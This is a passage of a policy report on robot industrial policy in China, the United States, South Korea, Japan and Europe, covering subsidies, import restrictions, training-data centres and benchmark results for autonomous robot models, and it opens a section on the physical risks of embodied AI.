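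In a later chapter of *Thesis in macroeconomics and Chinese economy* (2025), Ma examined more than 1,000 municipal policies for electric vehicles. Innovation grants and government purchasing substantially increased patenting among both carmakers and their suppliers, while purchase and investment subsidies had little effect. If humanoids are similar, the orders and trials that China is asking of state-owned companies in its June 2026 campaign could do more for the technology than discounts for private buyers. However, patents are an imperfect measure, and a state-owned company with a quota to fill may be a less demanding customer than a taxi fleet that has to run its cars every day.

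The comparison is also biased by hindsight. People cite electric cars because the industry succeeded, and overcapacity looks like a wise investment only in industries where demand eventually grew to match capacity.

### Data that would settle the question

Much of the data needed to test whether subsidies make firms adopt industrial robots sooner probably exists already. Cheng and colleagues surveyed the same firms again in 2018 and added three provinces. Matching the survey answers to Ma's list of subsidy dates would show whether firms in cities that introduced a subsidy bought robots earlier than similar firms elsewhere. City governments also hold records of subsidy applications. Firms that narrowly missed qualifying make a good comparison group because they resemble those that narrowly qualified.

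Robot purchases after a subsidy ends are as important for judging its effect as purchases while it is available. If purchases jump and then fall below their old level, the subsidy mainly led firms to buy robots earlier than they would have otherwise. If purchases stay high, the subsidy created lasting demand, perhaps because firms learned to use robots or suppliers lowered their prices.

Sales are a poor measure of how much humanoids are used, so other data are needed. The most useful figures would be the hours each robot works a year after delivery, how often a person has to intervene, and whether customers order more or renew their leases at full price. The ministries running the June campaign could collect these figures both from their trial sites and from workplaces that applied and were turned down.

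## How other states promote and restrict robots

China supports its robot industry in more ways than any other leading user of robots. The United States has acted mainly to keep foreign robots out. South Korea promotes robots under a special law and has begun to protect its robot makers from cheap imports. Japan has paid care homes to try robots, while Germany and the European Union (EU) mostly fund research and leave companies to buy robots themselves.

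| State | Main levers | Sums | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Agency research, tax write-offs, a bar on new foreign mobile robots | $13.4 billion Pentagon request for autonomous systems, 2026 | No national strategy; report on import talks due by 26 April 2027 |
| South Korea | Five-year robot plans, tax credits, humanoid alliance, anti-dumping duties | More than 3 trillion won, public and private, by 2030 | Fourth plan runs from 2024 to 2028 |
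| Japan | Research, care-robot subsidies, shared training data | 387 billion yen for AI models, data and AI-controlled machines, fiscal 2026 | AI Basic Plan adopted in December 2025 |
| Germany | Research, faster depreciation | €20 million for a national robotics institute | Institute funded to mid-2028 |
| EU | Research grants, AI strategy | $183.5 million for robotics research, 2023 to 2025 | Robotics is one sector of the 2025 Apply AI Strategy |

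The sums are not comparable because the Korean figure includes private investment, the Japanese one covers AI well beyond robots, and the American one is for the armed forces.

### Strategies and research money

South Korea has the most formal system outside China. Its Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act of 2008 requires the government to write a new plan every five years. In December 2023 the industry ministry set a goal of a million robots in use by 2030, with more than 3 trillion won (about $2 billion) of public and private investment. The International Federation of Robotics' 2025 survey of national research programmes put government funding under the fourth plan at $128 million, so most of the 3 trillion won would have to come from companies or other budgets.

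Korea had nearly 400,000 industrial robots in use in 2023 and installs about 30,000 a year. To reach its goal of a million robots, it would also need several hundred thousand service robots, such as the machines that carry dishes in restaurants.

Japan's New Robot Strategy of 2015 aimed to double the yearly market for robots in manufacturing to 1.2 trillion yen by 2020, and to raise the market outside manufacturing twentyfold to the same level. According to their trade association, Japanese makers of industrial robots received orders worth less than 900 billion yen in 2020, even including exports, so Japan almost certainly missed the manufacturing target. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, but probably not most of it.

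The EU and Germany promote robotics mainly through research grants. In 2014 the European Commission promised 700 million euros for a robotics partnership called SPARC, and industry promised three times as much. Germany's main recent project is the Robotics Institute Germany, a network of universities and research centres with 20 million euros in funding over four years. That is 5 million euros a year, not much more than the 30 million yuan (about 4 million euros) that one Shanghai district will pay towards a single component project.

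The United States is one of the few leading industrial countries without a central robotics strategy, according to *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World*, an overview from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. According to the overview, the way agencies divide federal money is a bigger problem than the amount. The National Science Foundation funds basic research, NASA funds space robots, the National Institutes of Health fund medical robots, and the Pentagon's research agency funds military ones. The closest to a common programme was the National Robotics Initiative, which ran from 2012 to 2022 and focused on robots that work alongside people.

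The Pentagon is now by far the biggest spender. It requested $53.6 billion for autonomous systems and drones in 2027, on top of its request for 2026. Some of this work may eventually reach factories, but IEEE RAS points out that the Pentagon's mandate does not include helping companies scale up civilian products.

The U.S. Congress is considering a commission of 18 experts that would recommend a robotics strategy. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House's *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026) on 3 February with one Democrat and another Republican. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Senate's *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026) on 4 June. The House bill went to four committees and the Senate bill to one.

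*Effort to establish a National Commission on Robotics advances in Congress* (Demaitre, 2026) lists the topics the proposed commission would study: competitiveness, technological advantage, foreign policies, partnerships, recruitment of skilled workers, and supply chains. The list does not include accidents, safety standards, or the workers whom robots might replace. The commission's task is to find out how America can lead, though it could perhaps study the omitted subjects too.

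Robot makers support the bills. Jeff Burnstein, who heads A3, the industry's main American trade association, told Demaitre that the commission "could be the first major step" towards a national strategy. A3 has published its own strategy, which includes proposals for a federal robotics office, tax incentives for buyers and training for workers. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, wants faster adoption and tougher restrictions on Chinese technology.

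A president could act without waiting for a commission. In December 2025, Robotics and Automation News cited a Politico report that the Trump administration was considering an executive order on robotics for 2026, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was "all in" on speeding up the industry. A year later, there is no sign that an order was issued. The related orders that IEEE RAS lists concern drones, missile defence and AI for science.

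### The American bar on new foreign robots

The administration moved faster against imports. In July 2026 news outlets reported a ban on Chinese humanoids, as in ChinaTechNews' *FCC Bans Import of Chinese-Made Humanoid Robots, Targeting China's Dominance in Market* (2026). The measure is broader than that in some ways and narrower in others. It came about as follows, according to the formal notice from the FCC (2026), the Federal Communications Commission, which authorises electronic devices:

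1. On 27 July a group of security agencies, which the White House had convened, sent the FCC a finding that foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" pose an unacceptable risk to national security.
2. The next day the FCC added these robots to its Covered List of risky equipment. The law gave it no choice once it had received the finding.
3. Equipment on the list cannot receive a new FCC authorisation. Most electronic devices need one before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States.
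4. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, can exempt a robot or a class of robots that it considers safe.

The White House's group therefore made the decision and the FCC carried it out. The Pentagon had separately classified Unitree as a company with ties to the Chinese military, which Beijing disputes. The July measure does not depend on that classification and applies to robots from every foreign country. The headline of AFP's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026) correctly indicates this scope, but the measure also covers other kinds of robots.

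The American law firm Sidley (2026) lists the covered robots as humanoids, four-legged robots, autonomous mobile robots and other wheeled or tracked ground machines. *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), by the law firm Crowell, gives the full definition. A covered robot moves over the ground, works at a distance from its operator, weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), and has a sensor, a network connection and software that controls it. Campbell (2026) pointed out in *The US government's robot ban also includes vacuums* that robot vacuum cleaners fit this description. In August the FCC added that automated vehicles that carry goods along set routes in warehouses may fit it too.

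The measure exempts fixed arms, which make up nearly all the machines in the standard counts of industrial robots. It applies to embodied AI and to simpler mobile robots.

LexBlog (2026), a site for lawyers' articles, explains that "foreign-produced" here covers any robot that fails the government's Buy American test. To pass, a maker must build the robot in the United States and buy enough of the parts there. Crowell gives the threshold as more than 65% of the cost of components until the end of 2028, and 75% from 2029. A humanoid with $40,000 worth of parts would need more than $26,000 of American ones now and about $30,000 in 2029. A robot that an American company assembles in Ohio around imported motors and gears could therefore count as foreign-produced.

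That could be a serious problem for the makers the measure seems likely to help, because they depend on foreign components, as Beard told Congress. Exemptions may soften the effect, depending on how readily the Pentagon grants them.

The restriction will probably have little immediate effect on the number of humanoids at work in America. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops can still import and sell models that are already authorised, and owners can keep using theirs. Most humanoids also stay in China. The restriction will matter more as today's models go out of date, which happens quickly in this industry. It may affect warehouses sooner, because they already rely on mobile robots for daily work. Although humanoids are its best-known target, the restriction could therefore slow the spread of mobile robots that have already proved useful.

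The rule's stated purpose is security. The agencies warned that hostile actors could use the robots to watch Americans or "remotely commandeer" them. These are reasonable worries about any networked machine with cameras and motors, but a rule based on where a robot was made addresses them crudely. It stops a new Japanese model with good security and leaves an older Chinese one on sale. The rule is better suited to the agencies' other concern, dependence on foreign suppliers. ChinaTechNews notes that it may also protect American developers from price competition while doing little to slow China's industry.

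The July measure prevents private buyers, such as warehouses, from purchasing some new foreign robots, but it does not cover purchases by the federal government. Two bills in Congress would restrict those. The American Security Robotics Act (H.R. 8189), a bipartisan bill proposed in early 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying or operating humanoids and other uncrewed ground vehicles made by foreign adversaries, chiefly China. A Senate bill, S. 3275, would bar federal agencies from acquiring AI-equipped humanoids from companies that supply the armed forces of China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, Demaitre reports.

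### Talks before tariffs

Fixed arms fall under a separate investigation into imports of robots and industrial machinery, which the U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) opened on 2 September 2025. It was opened under a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. Politico reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick told company executives at a closed meeting in June 2026 that the department was studying state-subsidised Chinese robots and that "robotic arms are coming", according to AsiaOne's *US Commerce Secretary signals possible action on Chinese robots after review* (2026). Reuters could not confirm the report.

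On 28 October President Trump signed a proclamation declaring that imports of robotics, industrial machinery and their parts threaten national security (The White House, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components*, 2026). It sets no tariff and names no country, according to Stan's *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the trade representative must negotiate with trading partners of their choice and report to the president within 180 days. If the talks fail, he may impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a programme to attract investment in American production.

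EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary must monitor imports during the talks, and that Trump had ordered similar talks on wind turbines six days earlier. There were still no new tariffs on 17 November, when Sun's *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (2026) gave 26 April 2027 as the end of the 180-day period.

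One reason for caution may be that a general tariff would hit allies hardest. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, attributes America's trade deficit in industrial robots mainly to decades of specialisation in friendly countries, led by Japan, Germany and South Korea (FDD, 2025). Some of these countries' companies also build in the United States. Japan's FANUC, for example, announced a $90 million plant in Michigan in March 2026.

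American factories would pay too. Tariffs on metal products already add 15% to the cost of importing some fixed industrial machinery, a temporarily reduced rate according to the White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*. If a 15% duty applied to a $60,000 robot that saves its owner $20,000 a year, and the seller passed on the full cost, the robot would take almost three and a half years to pay for itself instead of three. Replacing imports would also be slow. The United States imports about half of the machine tools it uses, and Sun calculates that domestic output would have to grow by 63% to 83% to replace those imports.

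South Korea also faces a choice between helping its robot makers and helping its robot users. After a complaint by HD Hyundai Robotics, the country's largest maker of industrial robots, the Korea Trade Commission preliminarily found in September 2025 that Chinese and Japanese companies were selling robot arms at unfairly low prices. It proposed provisional duties of about 21% to 44%. These would outweigh most of the help that Korean buyers get from the state.

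Germany has been more open to foreign owners. When the Chinese appliance maker Midea bid for Kuka, Germany's best-known robot maker, in 2016, the economy minister looked for a European buyer but found none, and the government allowed the sale. The government tightened its rules on foreign takeovers the next year.

### What the buyer gets

Tax rules outside China offer much less than the average Chinese city subsidy, which covers 17.5% of the price. However, they apply to most equipment and do not require a company to buy a local brand.

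Since 2025, American companies have again been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. On a $100,000 robot, at the federal tax rate of 21%, this saves $21,000 that year. Ordinary depreciation would eventually save the same amount, so the company benefits only by getting the money earlier. At an interest rate of 8%, that benefit is worth about $2,900, or 3% of the robot's price, compared with equal deductions over five years.

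Germany allows faster depreciation for equipment bought between July 2025 and the end of 2027. A company can deduct up to 30% of the remaining value each year, so after three years it can have deducted 65,700 euros of the price of a 100,000-euro robot. This too changes the timing of the tax rather than the total.

South Korea is a well-known example of a government reducing its support. In August 2017 it proposed cutting the tax credit for productivity-raising equipment from 3% to 1% of the price for large companies, and from 5% to 3% for medium-sized ones. Small companies kept their 7% credit. The proposal reduced a tax discount and did not tax robots, although newspapers called it the world's first robot tax. For a robot that pays for itself in three years, losing two percentage points of credit adds about three weeks to the payback period.

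Korean robot installations fell after the tax change, from about 41,000 in 2016 to about 28,000 in 2019. The tax change was probably not the main cause, because it was so small and because electronics makers, the biggest buyers of robots, were cutting investment in the same period. The government raised the credits again for 2020. The episode is weak evidence of what an actual tax on robots would do.

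Japan has gone furthest in paying users, focusing on elder care, where few would buy a robot without a subsidy. Since the mid-2010s, prefectures have covered part of the price, often half or more up to a ceiling, when a care home buys a device that lifts residents, monitors them at night or helps them walk. The subsidies changed what care homes bought. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) used differences in subsidies between prefectures to predict which nursing homes would adopt robots, a method that works only if the subsidies affect adoption.

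But only about one in ten of the more than 9,000 Japanese care institutions surveyed in 2019 had introduced any care robot, according to *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) by the anthropologist James Wright. Wright spent months in a care home where staff had to fetch, clean, start up and supervise the machines. This added to their work, and several robots ended up in a cupboard.

### Public money for embodied AI

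South Korea has copied more of China's approach to humanoids than the other states have. In April 2025 its industry ministry launched the K-Humanoid Alliance, whose roughly 40 members include leading universities, LG, Doosan and Rainbow Robotics, a humanoid maker that Samsung controls. The members are to develop a shared AI model for robots and, by 2028, a humanoid that weighs less than 60 kilograms, lifts 20 kilograms and moves at 2.5 metres a second. The ministry spoke of more than a trillion won of public and private investment by 2030. The alliance's targets are specifications for a robot, whereas the Chinese campaign of June 2026 set targets for workplaces.

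In November 2025 President Lee Jae-myung announced about 6 trillion won over five years to bring AI into Korean industry. The money is for robots, cars, ships, household appliances and semiconductors.

Japan has concentrated on data and models. Toyota and other companies belong to the AI Robot Association, which began work in 2024 to collect recordings of robot movements that its members can share. The state's technology agency, NEDO, backs the effort with about 20 billion yen. The association serves a similar purpose to the Chinese training grounds, but companies run it and the state has set no quota of robots. The cabinet's AI Basic Plan of December 2025 treats "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines, as an area in which Japan's experience with robots could make up for its weakness in chatbots. The economy ministry's budget for the year from April 2026 included a combined 387 billion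 yen for physical AI, domestic AI models and data infrastructure.

The EU has tended to treat robots as part of AI policy. Its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 named robotics as one of about ten sectors where it wants faster adoption, and directed about a billion euros from existing programmes to those sectors as a group. The EU also has binding rules on machinery and AI, which give European robot makers a legal framework that American makers mostly lack, though some European makers would prefer more funding.

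### Three routes to high robot density

South Korea, Germany and Japan each have more than twice as many robots per manufacturing worker as China, and they reached those levels in different ways.

Japan built up robot makers and robot users together. In 1980 its government helped set up a leasing company, with cheap loans from a state bank, so that small factories could rent robots they could not afford to buy. It also gave buyers extra depreciation. These measures partly resembled the "robots as a service" that Chinese ministries now promote, but the robot arms of 1980 already did useful work in welding and painting. Imports still make up only 2% of Japan's robot installations, according to IEEE RAS.

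In Germany, the car industry was mainly responsible for the spread of industrial robots. Car makers and their suppliers paid high wages that robots could save, and they had long production runs and engineers who knew how to build automated lines. The state paid for research and technical training but offered little support specific to robots.

Korea's robot density is due mostly to a few very large electronics and car companies, which could automate whole factories at once. They had been doing so for years before the 2008 robot law, and they bought many of their robot arms from Japan. The law therefore can't have started the process, but it may have helped smaller companies follow.

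All three countries have large car or electronics industries and ageing workforces. Acemoglu and Restrepo linked ageing to faster automation, and the United States fits that pattern, with a younger workforce and fewer robots per worker than the other three. FDD instead blames decades of American underinvestment, and both explanations could be true. High robot density evidently does not require targets and purchase subsidies on the Chinese scale. But three rich countries are a weak guide to what China could have done without such policies, because Chinese wages were far lower when the country began to automate.

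## Whether a lead in factory robots leads to autonomous machines

China has nearly half of the world's industrial robots, and many people expect that lead to carry over to robots that work without a fixed program or an operator. Their argument has four steps:

1. China's robot and electric car industries already make most of the parts a humanoid needs, so Chinese companies can build bodies cheaply.
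2. Cheap bodies let companies and local governments run many robots in many places.
3. Those robots produce recordings of physical work that exist nowhere else.
4. Models trained on the recordings learn to work on their own, which sells more robots and yields more recordings.

*China Just Made Physical AI the Center of Its Economy*, an article in the newsletter Six Degrees of Robotics, argues that China's factory robots already solve part of the data problem "by accident", and that the training grounds in the 15th Five-Year Plan will turn this advantage into a "moat". In its view, a rival with a better model today would still fall behind, because China would have the better process for producing the next one.

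The evidence is good for the first step and gets weaker from there.

### Which parts China makes

Chinese carmakers have moved into robots by reusing their car technology. GAC's humanoid runs on batteries derived from its electric cars, and XPeng's navigates with the company's self-driving software, according to MERICS. China has 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid components. Unitree's G1 costs about €11,650, against roughly €25,800 for Tesla's Optimus and more than €120,000 for Boston Dynamics' Atlas. Chinese robot bodies are clearly cheap, although this comparison overstates the price gap because the G1 is much smaller than the other two.

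| Part | Main source for Chinese makers |
|---|---|
| Batteries, cameras, laser sensors | China, often from electric car suppliers |
| Motor units for joints, magnets | Mostly China |
| Precision ball screws | Schaeffler (Germany), THK and NSK (Japan) |
| Onboard computers | Mostly Nvidia (United States) |
| Simulation software | Mostly Nvidia |

A ball screw turns a motor's rotation into exact straight-line movement, and a cheap one wears out or loses precision. Six Degrees of Robotics estimates that 35% to 45% of China's high-value robot components come from Japan. A Chinese industry ranking that MERICS cites gives Japan an A for key components, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C.

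The dependence may be shrinking quickly. UBTech says more than 93% of the key components in its newest industrial humanoid, the Walker S3, are Chinese, according to Gasgoo's *UBTECH Unveils New-Generation Walker S3, Edge Computing Power Reaches 2,070 TOPS* (2026). That percentage doesn't show which components are foreign, and they could include the hardest ones to replace.

One of them is probably the computer. UBTech doesn't name the chip, but it says the robot can perform 2,070 trillion operations a second, the same number Nvidia advertises for Jetson Thor, its computer for robots. UBTech was among the first companies to receive a Jetson Thor.

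### The reliance on Nvidia

Unitree, Galbot, EngineAI and Agibot also got early Jetson Thor modules. Unitree and Galbot rely on Nvidia for software too. Unitree trains complex movements in Isaac Lab, where thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, and Galbot used Isaac Sim to generate its collection of simulated hand grasps.

American export controls have concentrated on the chips that train large models in data centres. Jetson modules are poorly suited to such training because they have low memory bandwidth and can't be linked together, but MERICS warns that Washington could still restrict them as they become more powerful. If it did, robots that already have the modules would keep working. For new robots, makers would have to adapt their models to Chinese chips, which would probably take time and reduce performance but not stop production.

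### Why factory arms teach a general robot little

A welding arm's log typically records joint positions, motor currents and fault codes. It usually lacks the camera images and instructions that a vision-language-action model learns from, and the movements it records are ones an engineer programmed.

The log is also repetitive. An arm with a 60-second cycle makes the same movements 960 times in a 16-hour day, and the repeats after the first add almost no new information. The arm never searches for a part that rolled away or tries a second grip. Two million such arms therefore provide little useful training data for their number.

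The factories are more useful than the logs because they have engineers who know how to fit robots into a production line and managers who are used to buying them. The government relies on this experience in its June 2026 campaign, in which it asks factories to open workstations to humanoids. This experience makes autonomous robots easier to sell and install, but developers still have to make the robots autonomous.

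### What the training grounds record

Xinhua reported in September that China had more than 70 training grounds for embodied AI by the end of June 2026, with more than 40 others under construction or planned. Robots there repeatedly grasp water bottles, put trays into microwave ovens and scan parcel labels. Operators in motion-capture suits fold laundry and smooth sheets while sensors record them.

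The planned output is large. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that a site in Cixi, Zhejiang province, opened in May with 40 robots and is expected to provide more than 90 hours of effective training a day. If 70 sites matched that, they would produce about 6,300 hours a day. By comparison, RoboDojo, a robot test described below, supplies 18 hours of recordings for training models on 18 real-world tasks.

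Even the Cixi plan comes to just over two hours per robot per day, and practice elsewhere has been less efficient. *China's Humanoid Robots Aren't Smart Enough to Take Your Job*, a Reuters investigation by Chen, Baptista and Park (2026), describes a centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, with more than 100 humanoids and a dozen trainers. An experienced trainer gets one usable movement in 50 attempts, and a novice may get one in 300. If each attempt takes 30 seconds, the experienced trainer gets a usable movement every 25 minutes and the novice gets one every two and a half hours.

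Liuzhou has about eight robots per trainer, so it clearly isn't short of robots. This weakens the second step of the argument, because cheaper robots don't produce more recordings if each one needs a person to guide it. China can hire many trainers, but so can countries with lower wages.

UBTech won an $18 million contract to supply the Liuzhou site. Three staff members told Reuters that the centre depends on subsidies and has no clear path to profit, because its costs are high and its data sell for little. Shared sites may be worth more to robot companies than the low price of the data. Zhang Haiwei, who founded a robotics company in Hangzhou, told Xinhua that training data for a single application used to cost a company tens of millions of yuan, and that the city's shared base now offers everything in one place.

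An industry standard for the quality of such data was due to take effect on 1 November 2026. It could raise the price of useful recordings by helping buyers identify them.

Some training grounds also prepare robots for particular jobs. At a robot school in Hangzhou, four of the first 30 robots had been put to work after more than two months, according to Guangming Online's *Out of the robot classroom* (2026). One inspects a Nestlé workshop in Tianjin, another guides museum visitors, a third gives tours of the school, and the fourth plays the piano in South Korea.

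### Whether data from one robot help another

Pooling recordings from 70 sites is useful only if data from one robot can train a different one. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes robot data as "siloed by body", because each arm has its own joints, gripper, cameras and control interface. For example, if a recorded movement turns the elbow 12 degrees, a hand 40 centimetres from that joint moves about 8 centimetres. On a robot whose hand is 60 centimetres from the elbow, the same turn moves the hand almost 13 centimetres, knocking over the cup it was supposed to pick up.

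Researchers can reduce the problem by recording where the hand goes instead of how the joints turn, but hands and cameras still differ between robots. The best-known attempt to pool data, Open X-Embodiment, covered 22 types of robot. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a model trained on the pooled data beat the original methods in four of five cases where little data existed. Where a robot had plenty of its own data, the pooled model did no better than one trained on that robot's data alone.

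Newer experiments are more encouraging. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) used simulated data from several robot bodies to train models for real ones. Representing behaviour in a way that carries over between bodies raised the real robots' task progress by 28%. This measure includes partly finished tasks, so the rise in completed tasks may have been different.

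*LM-X* (2026) tested its model on seven real tasks with four robots. The model succeeded 73.5% of the time, against 50.7% for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. The gap was smaller on the two tasks that used a robot absent from the model's original training data, at 80% against 72.5%. With 20 trials per task, that is 32 successes against 29, which could easily be chance. Both models had also been trained on demonstrations of the tasks beforehand, so the result shows that a model can adapt to a new robot when given demonstrations.

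The American company Physical Intelligence went further with *π0.7* (2026), which got robots to rearrange objects without any recordings of those robots doing the task. Dexterous jobs such as folding laundry were harder to transfer. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) points out that researchers still poorly understand which recordings from robots with different bodies help, and why.

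Better transfer of recordings between robot models would not clearly favour China. It would make the data spread over China's 400 or more humanoid models much more useful, but it would also let foreign companies combine data from whatever robots they have, or buy Chinese recordings, which would make China's lead easier to copy.

### Speed and reliability in factories

Some recent figures are much better than the half of human efficiency that UBTech's founder estimated, although they are for single workstations. People's Daily Online reports three from Chinese factories in 2026, all supplied by the robot makers:

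- Aitu's robots separate pieces of fabric with a 97% success rate, for one type of fabric and one product.
- A G2 robot from PIABOT Robotics completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics factory without an error, or one every 12.6 seconds.
- Another G2 taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds. A worker took about 18, so at its best the robot makes 40% more parts per hour.

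Embodied robots can therefore beat people at narrow jobs. However, an ordinary robot arm might also be able to tap those holes. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says that humanoids still can't run a whole production process without people. He expects companies to spend the years to 2028 proving that robots can do individual steps.

None of the three includes a figure for hours between failures, which a factory manager would want most. If failures occur at random, the error-free eight-hour shift gives a rough lower limit of 2.7 hours for the average time between them, with 95% confidence. A robot that failed every three hours would still need someone nearby all day, so the trial would have to last weeks to show that it could work alone.

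American makers publish similar data about their own robots. Figure, a California company that makes humanoid robots, said in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over about 1,250 hours.

### Shows and work

The most famous Chinese robots dance, box and run races. Even when a person has chosen their moves or is steering them, their balance can be a real achievement of machine learning, because the motors must respond to every slip. But balance and walking are the skills that transfer best from one robot to another. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes controllers that learned to walk on about a thousand varied bodies and then worked on two Unitree robots they had never controlled.

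Handling objects is harder for robots than dancing, and a robot that dances well may be bad at it. Tang Wenbin, who runs a Chinese robotics company, told an industry panel in March 2026 that much of what people see is "dancing disguised as working", Reuters reported.

A video of real, autonomous work can mislead too, because the maker chooses the task. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested several models on low-cost arms. The models moved a pen successfully in 70% to 95% of attempts, but none succeeded in more than 10% of attempts at sorting objects selectively by colour. A viewer can learn more if someone moves the objects during the demonstration or asks for a different demonstration.

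### Independent tests of robot models

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by giving every model the same tasks. The research group, mostly from Chinese and American universities, takes no commercial funding for the test. It trained 30 models and tested them on 42 simulated tasks, and tested ten of them on 18 physical tasks, such as inserting a charger or hanging up mugs, using real two-armed robots. Three evaluators scored each real trial without knowing which model they were watching.

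Every model did poorly in the July 2026 results. On the real robots, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 came first with a success rate of 12.8%. The best Chinese model, InternVLA-A1, reached 7.2%, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 reached 1.7%. Human teleoperators succeeded every time with the same arms, so the hardware was good enough for the tasks. In simulation, the Chinese company Tencent had the best model, with a success rate of 8.8%. When the testers changed the lighting, background, objects and clutter, its score on the affected tasks fell by 93%.

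Chinese models do better on RoboChallenge, where developers send commands over the internet to ten real robots (*RoboChallenge*, 2025). Alibaba's model succeeded in 45% of trials there, according to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026). On a subset of the tasks it reached 40%, compared with 21.2% for π0.5 and 7.5% for GR00T. DM0, another Chinese model, reached 37% on RoboChallenge but completed none of its 180 real trials in RoboDojo. Part of the difference between the tests may come from who prepares the models, since developers tune their own for RoboChallenge.

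Among models that anyone can download, Chinese ones now seem about as good as American ones. Neither test included Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics or Figure's Helix, so the results don't show which country has the best model. But they make it hard to argue that China's factory robots or training grounds had given it a clear lead in autonomy by the summer of 2026.

### Language models without robot training

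In the autumn, systems that control the robot with a general AI model, trained mostly on text and images, overtook all of these models. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had no robot training, succeeded in 22.5% of RoboDojo's simulated trials, more than any robot-trained model then on the list.

Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *HexaShell*, gave the same model better tools. One control cycle works like this:

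1. The model asks for an object by name, such as "red cup", and a separate program outlines it in the camera images.
2. Ordinary geometry turns the outlines into a position, usually accurate to a few millimetres, so the language model doesn't have to judge distances.
3. The model writes a few lines of code to move an arm, and can check first whether the arm can reach.
4. It reads the result, looks again and writes the next lines.

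With these tools and no demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 69.9% of the simulated trials. The researchers then added about a page of written advice for most tasks, drawn from earlier attempts, and success rose to 85%. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reports a similar result for another system.

| System on RoboDojo's simulated tasks | All tasks | Precision tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 (Nvidia) | 1.3% | 0.7% |
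| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 6.9% | 5.5% |
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA (Tencent) | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, basic tools | 22.5% | 4.0% |
| GO-3 Nano Preview (Agibot) | 56.4% | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in HexaShell | 69.9% | 52.5% |
| PyRUA-REAL | 84.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra in HexaShell, with advice | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| Human teleoperators | 76.0% | 64.0% |

These results are the best evidence against the last step of the argument, that a lead in robot data brings a lead in autonomy. The largest improvement of 2026 came from a general model that had seen no demonstrations of the tasks. *GreenWAM* (2026) reports that a robot model trained on RoboDojo's own demonstrations reached only 10.5%. American companies make the strongest general models, and the best openly available Chinese ones are some months behind. That gap may close, but factory robots would contribute little to closing it.

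Robot data still matter for precise work. Agibot's GO-3, which combines a general agent with a model trained on robot movements, scores 32 points higher on precision tasks than a purely general system, according to the *Auriga Technical Report* (2026). Written advice drawn from trials also helps. In HexaShell, GPT-6 Astra plugged in a charger in 9 of 30 attempts without such advice, and in 28 when given 61 lines on matters such as how far to push and when to let go. But a competitor can obtain a page of advice from a modest number of attempts much more easily than years of recordings from 70 training grounds.

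Working in a factory is also harder than working in the simulation, which pauses while the model computes. A conveyor belt keeps moving, and in tests by Wen and colleagues, even a tenth of a second of delay made robot models miss moving targets. On real robots, Gao and colleagues' system succeeded in 76 of 90 trials, but these mostly involved stationary blocks, cups and toys. For fast or delicate work, a robot will probably still need a smaller model trained on movement data.

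The real arms in that experiment were Chinese, and an American model controlled them. This suggests another way for China to benefit from its manufacturing lead. If good general models become cheap and widely available, the companies that make the cheapest reliable robot bodies could lead sales of autonomous robots without developing the best AI. China would then lead in making and using the machines, but would depend on continued access to good models, foreign or its own.

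### What would show that the argument holds

The most direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the training grounds' recordings and one without, and try both on robots and tasks that the recordings don't cover. The data would be worth having if the first copy did much better and kept that advantage when both copies worked with the best general model available, since a robot maker could use that model too.

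Data from factories could be used to test whether deployment itself makes robots better. Makers would need to publish each month how many robots are at work, how many hours they run between failures and how often a person steps in. If interventions kept falling as a maker's fleet grew, and fell faster than for makers with few robots, deployment would be producing the improvement that the argument predicts. This test would work only if the jobs stayed equally difficult, because a company can also reduce interventions by choosing easier ones.

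The price of data would be another clue. If the recordings are the scarce input needed for autonomy, robot companies should be willing to pay enough for them to keep a centre like Liuzhou open without subsidies.

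## What can go wrong, and whether safety rules keep pace

A robot needs little autonomy to hurt someone, so the weak test results of today's robot models do not guarantee safety. Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into four groups: physical, informational, economic and social. Their list includes both harms that have already happened and harms they expect from more capable machines, so it is more useful for deciding what regulators should watch for than for judging what is common today.

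Physical harm can be deliberate or accidental. Someone may use a robot as a weapon or hijack someone else's. Accidents can come from a broken part, a badly specified goal or a failure to understand the situation. In one example, a humanoid puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. In another, a group of robots stuck in a jam runs people over while trying to free itself.

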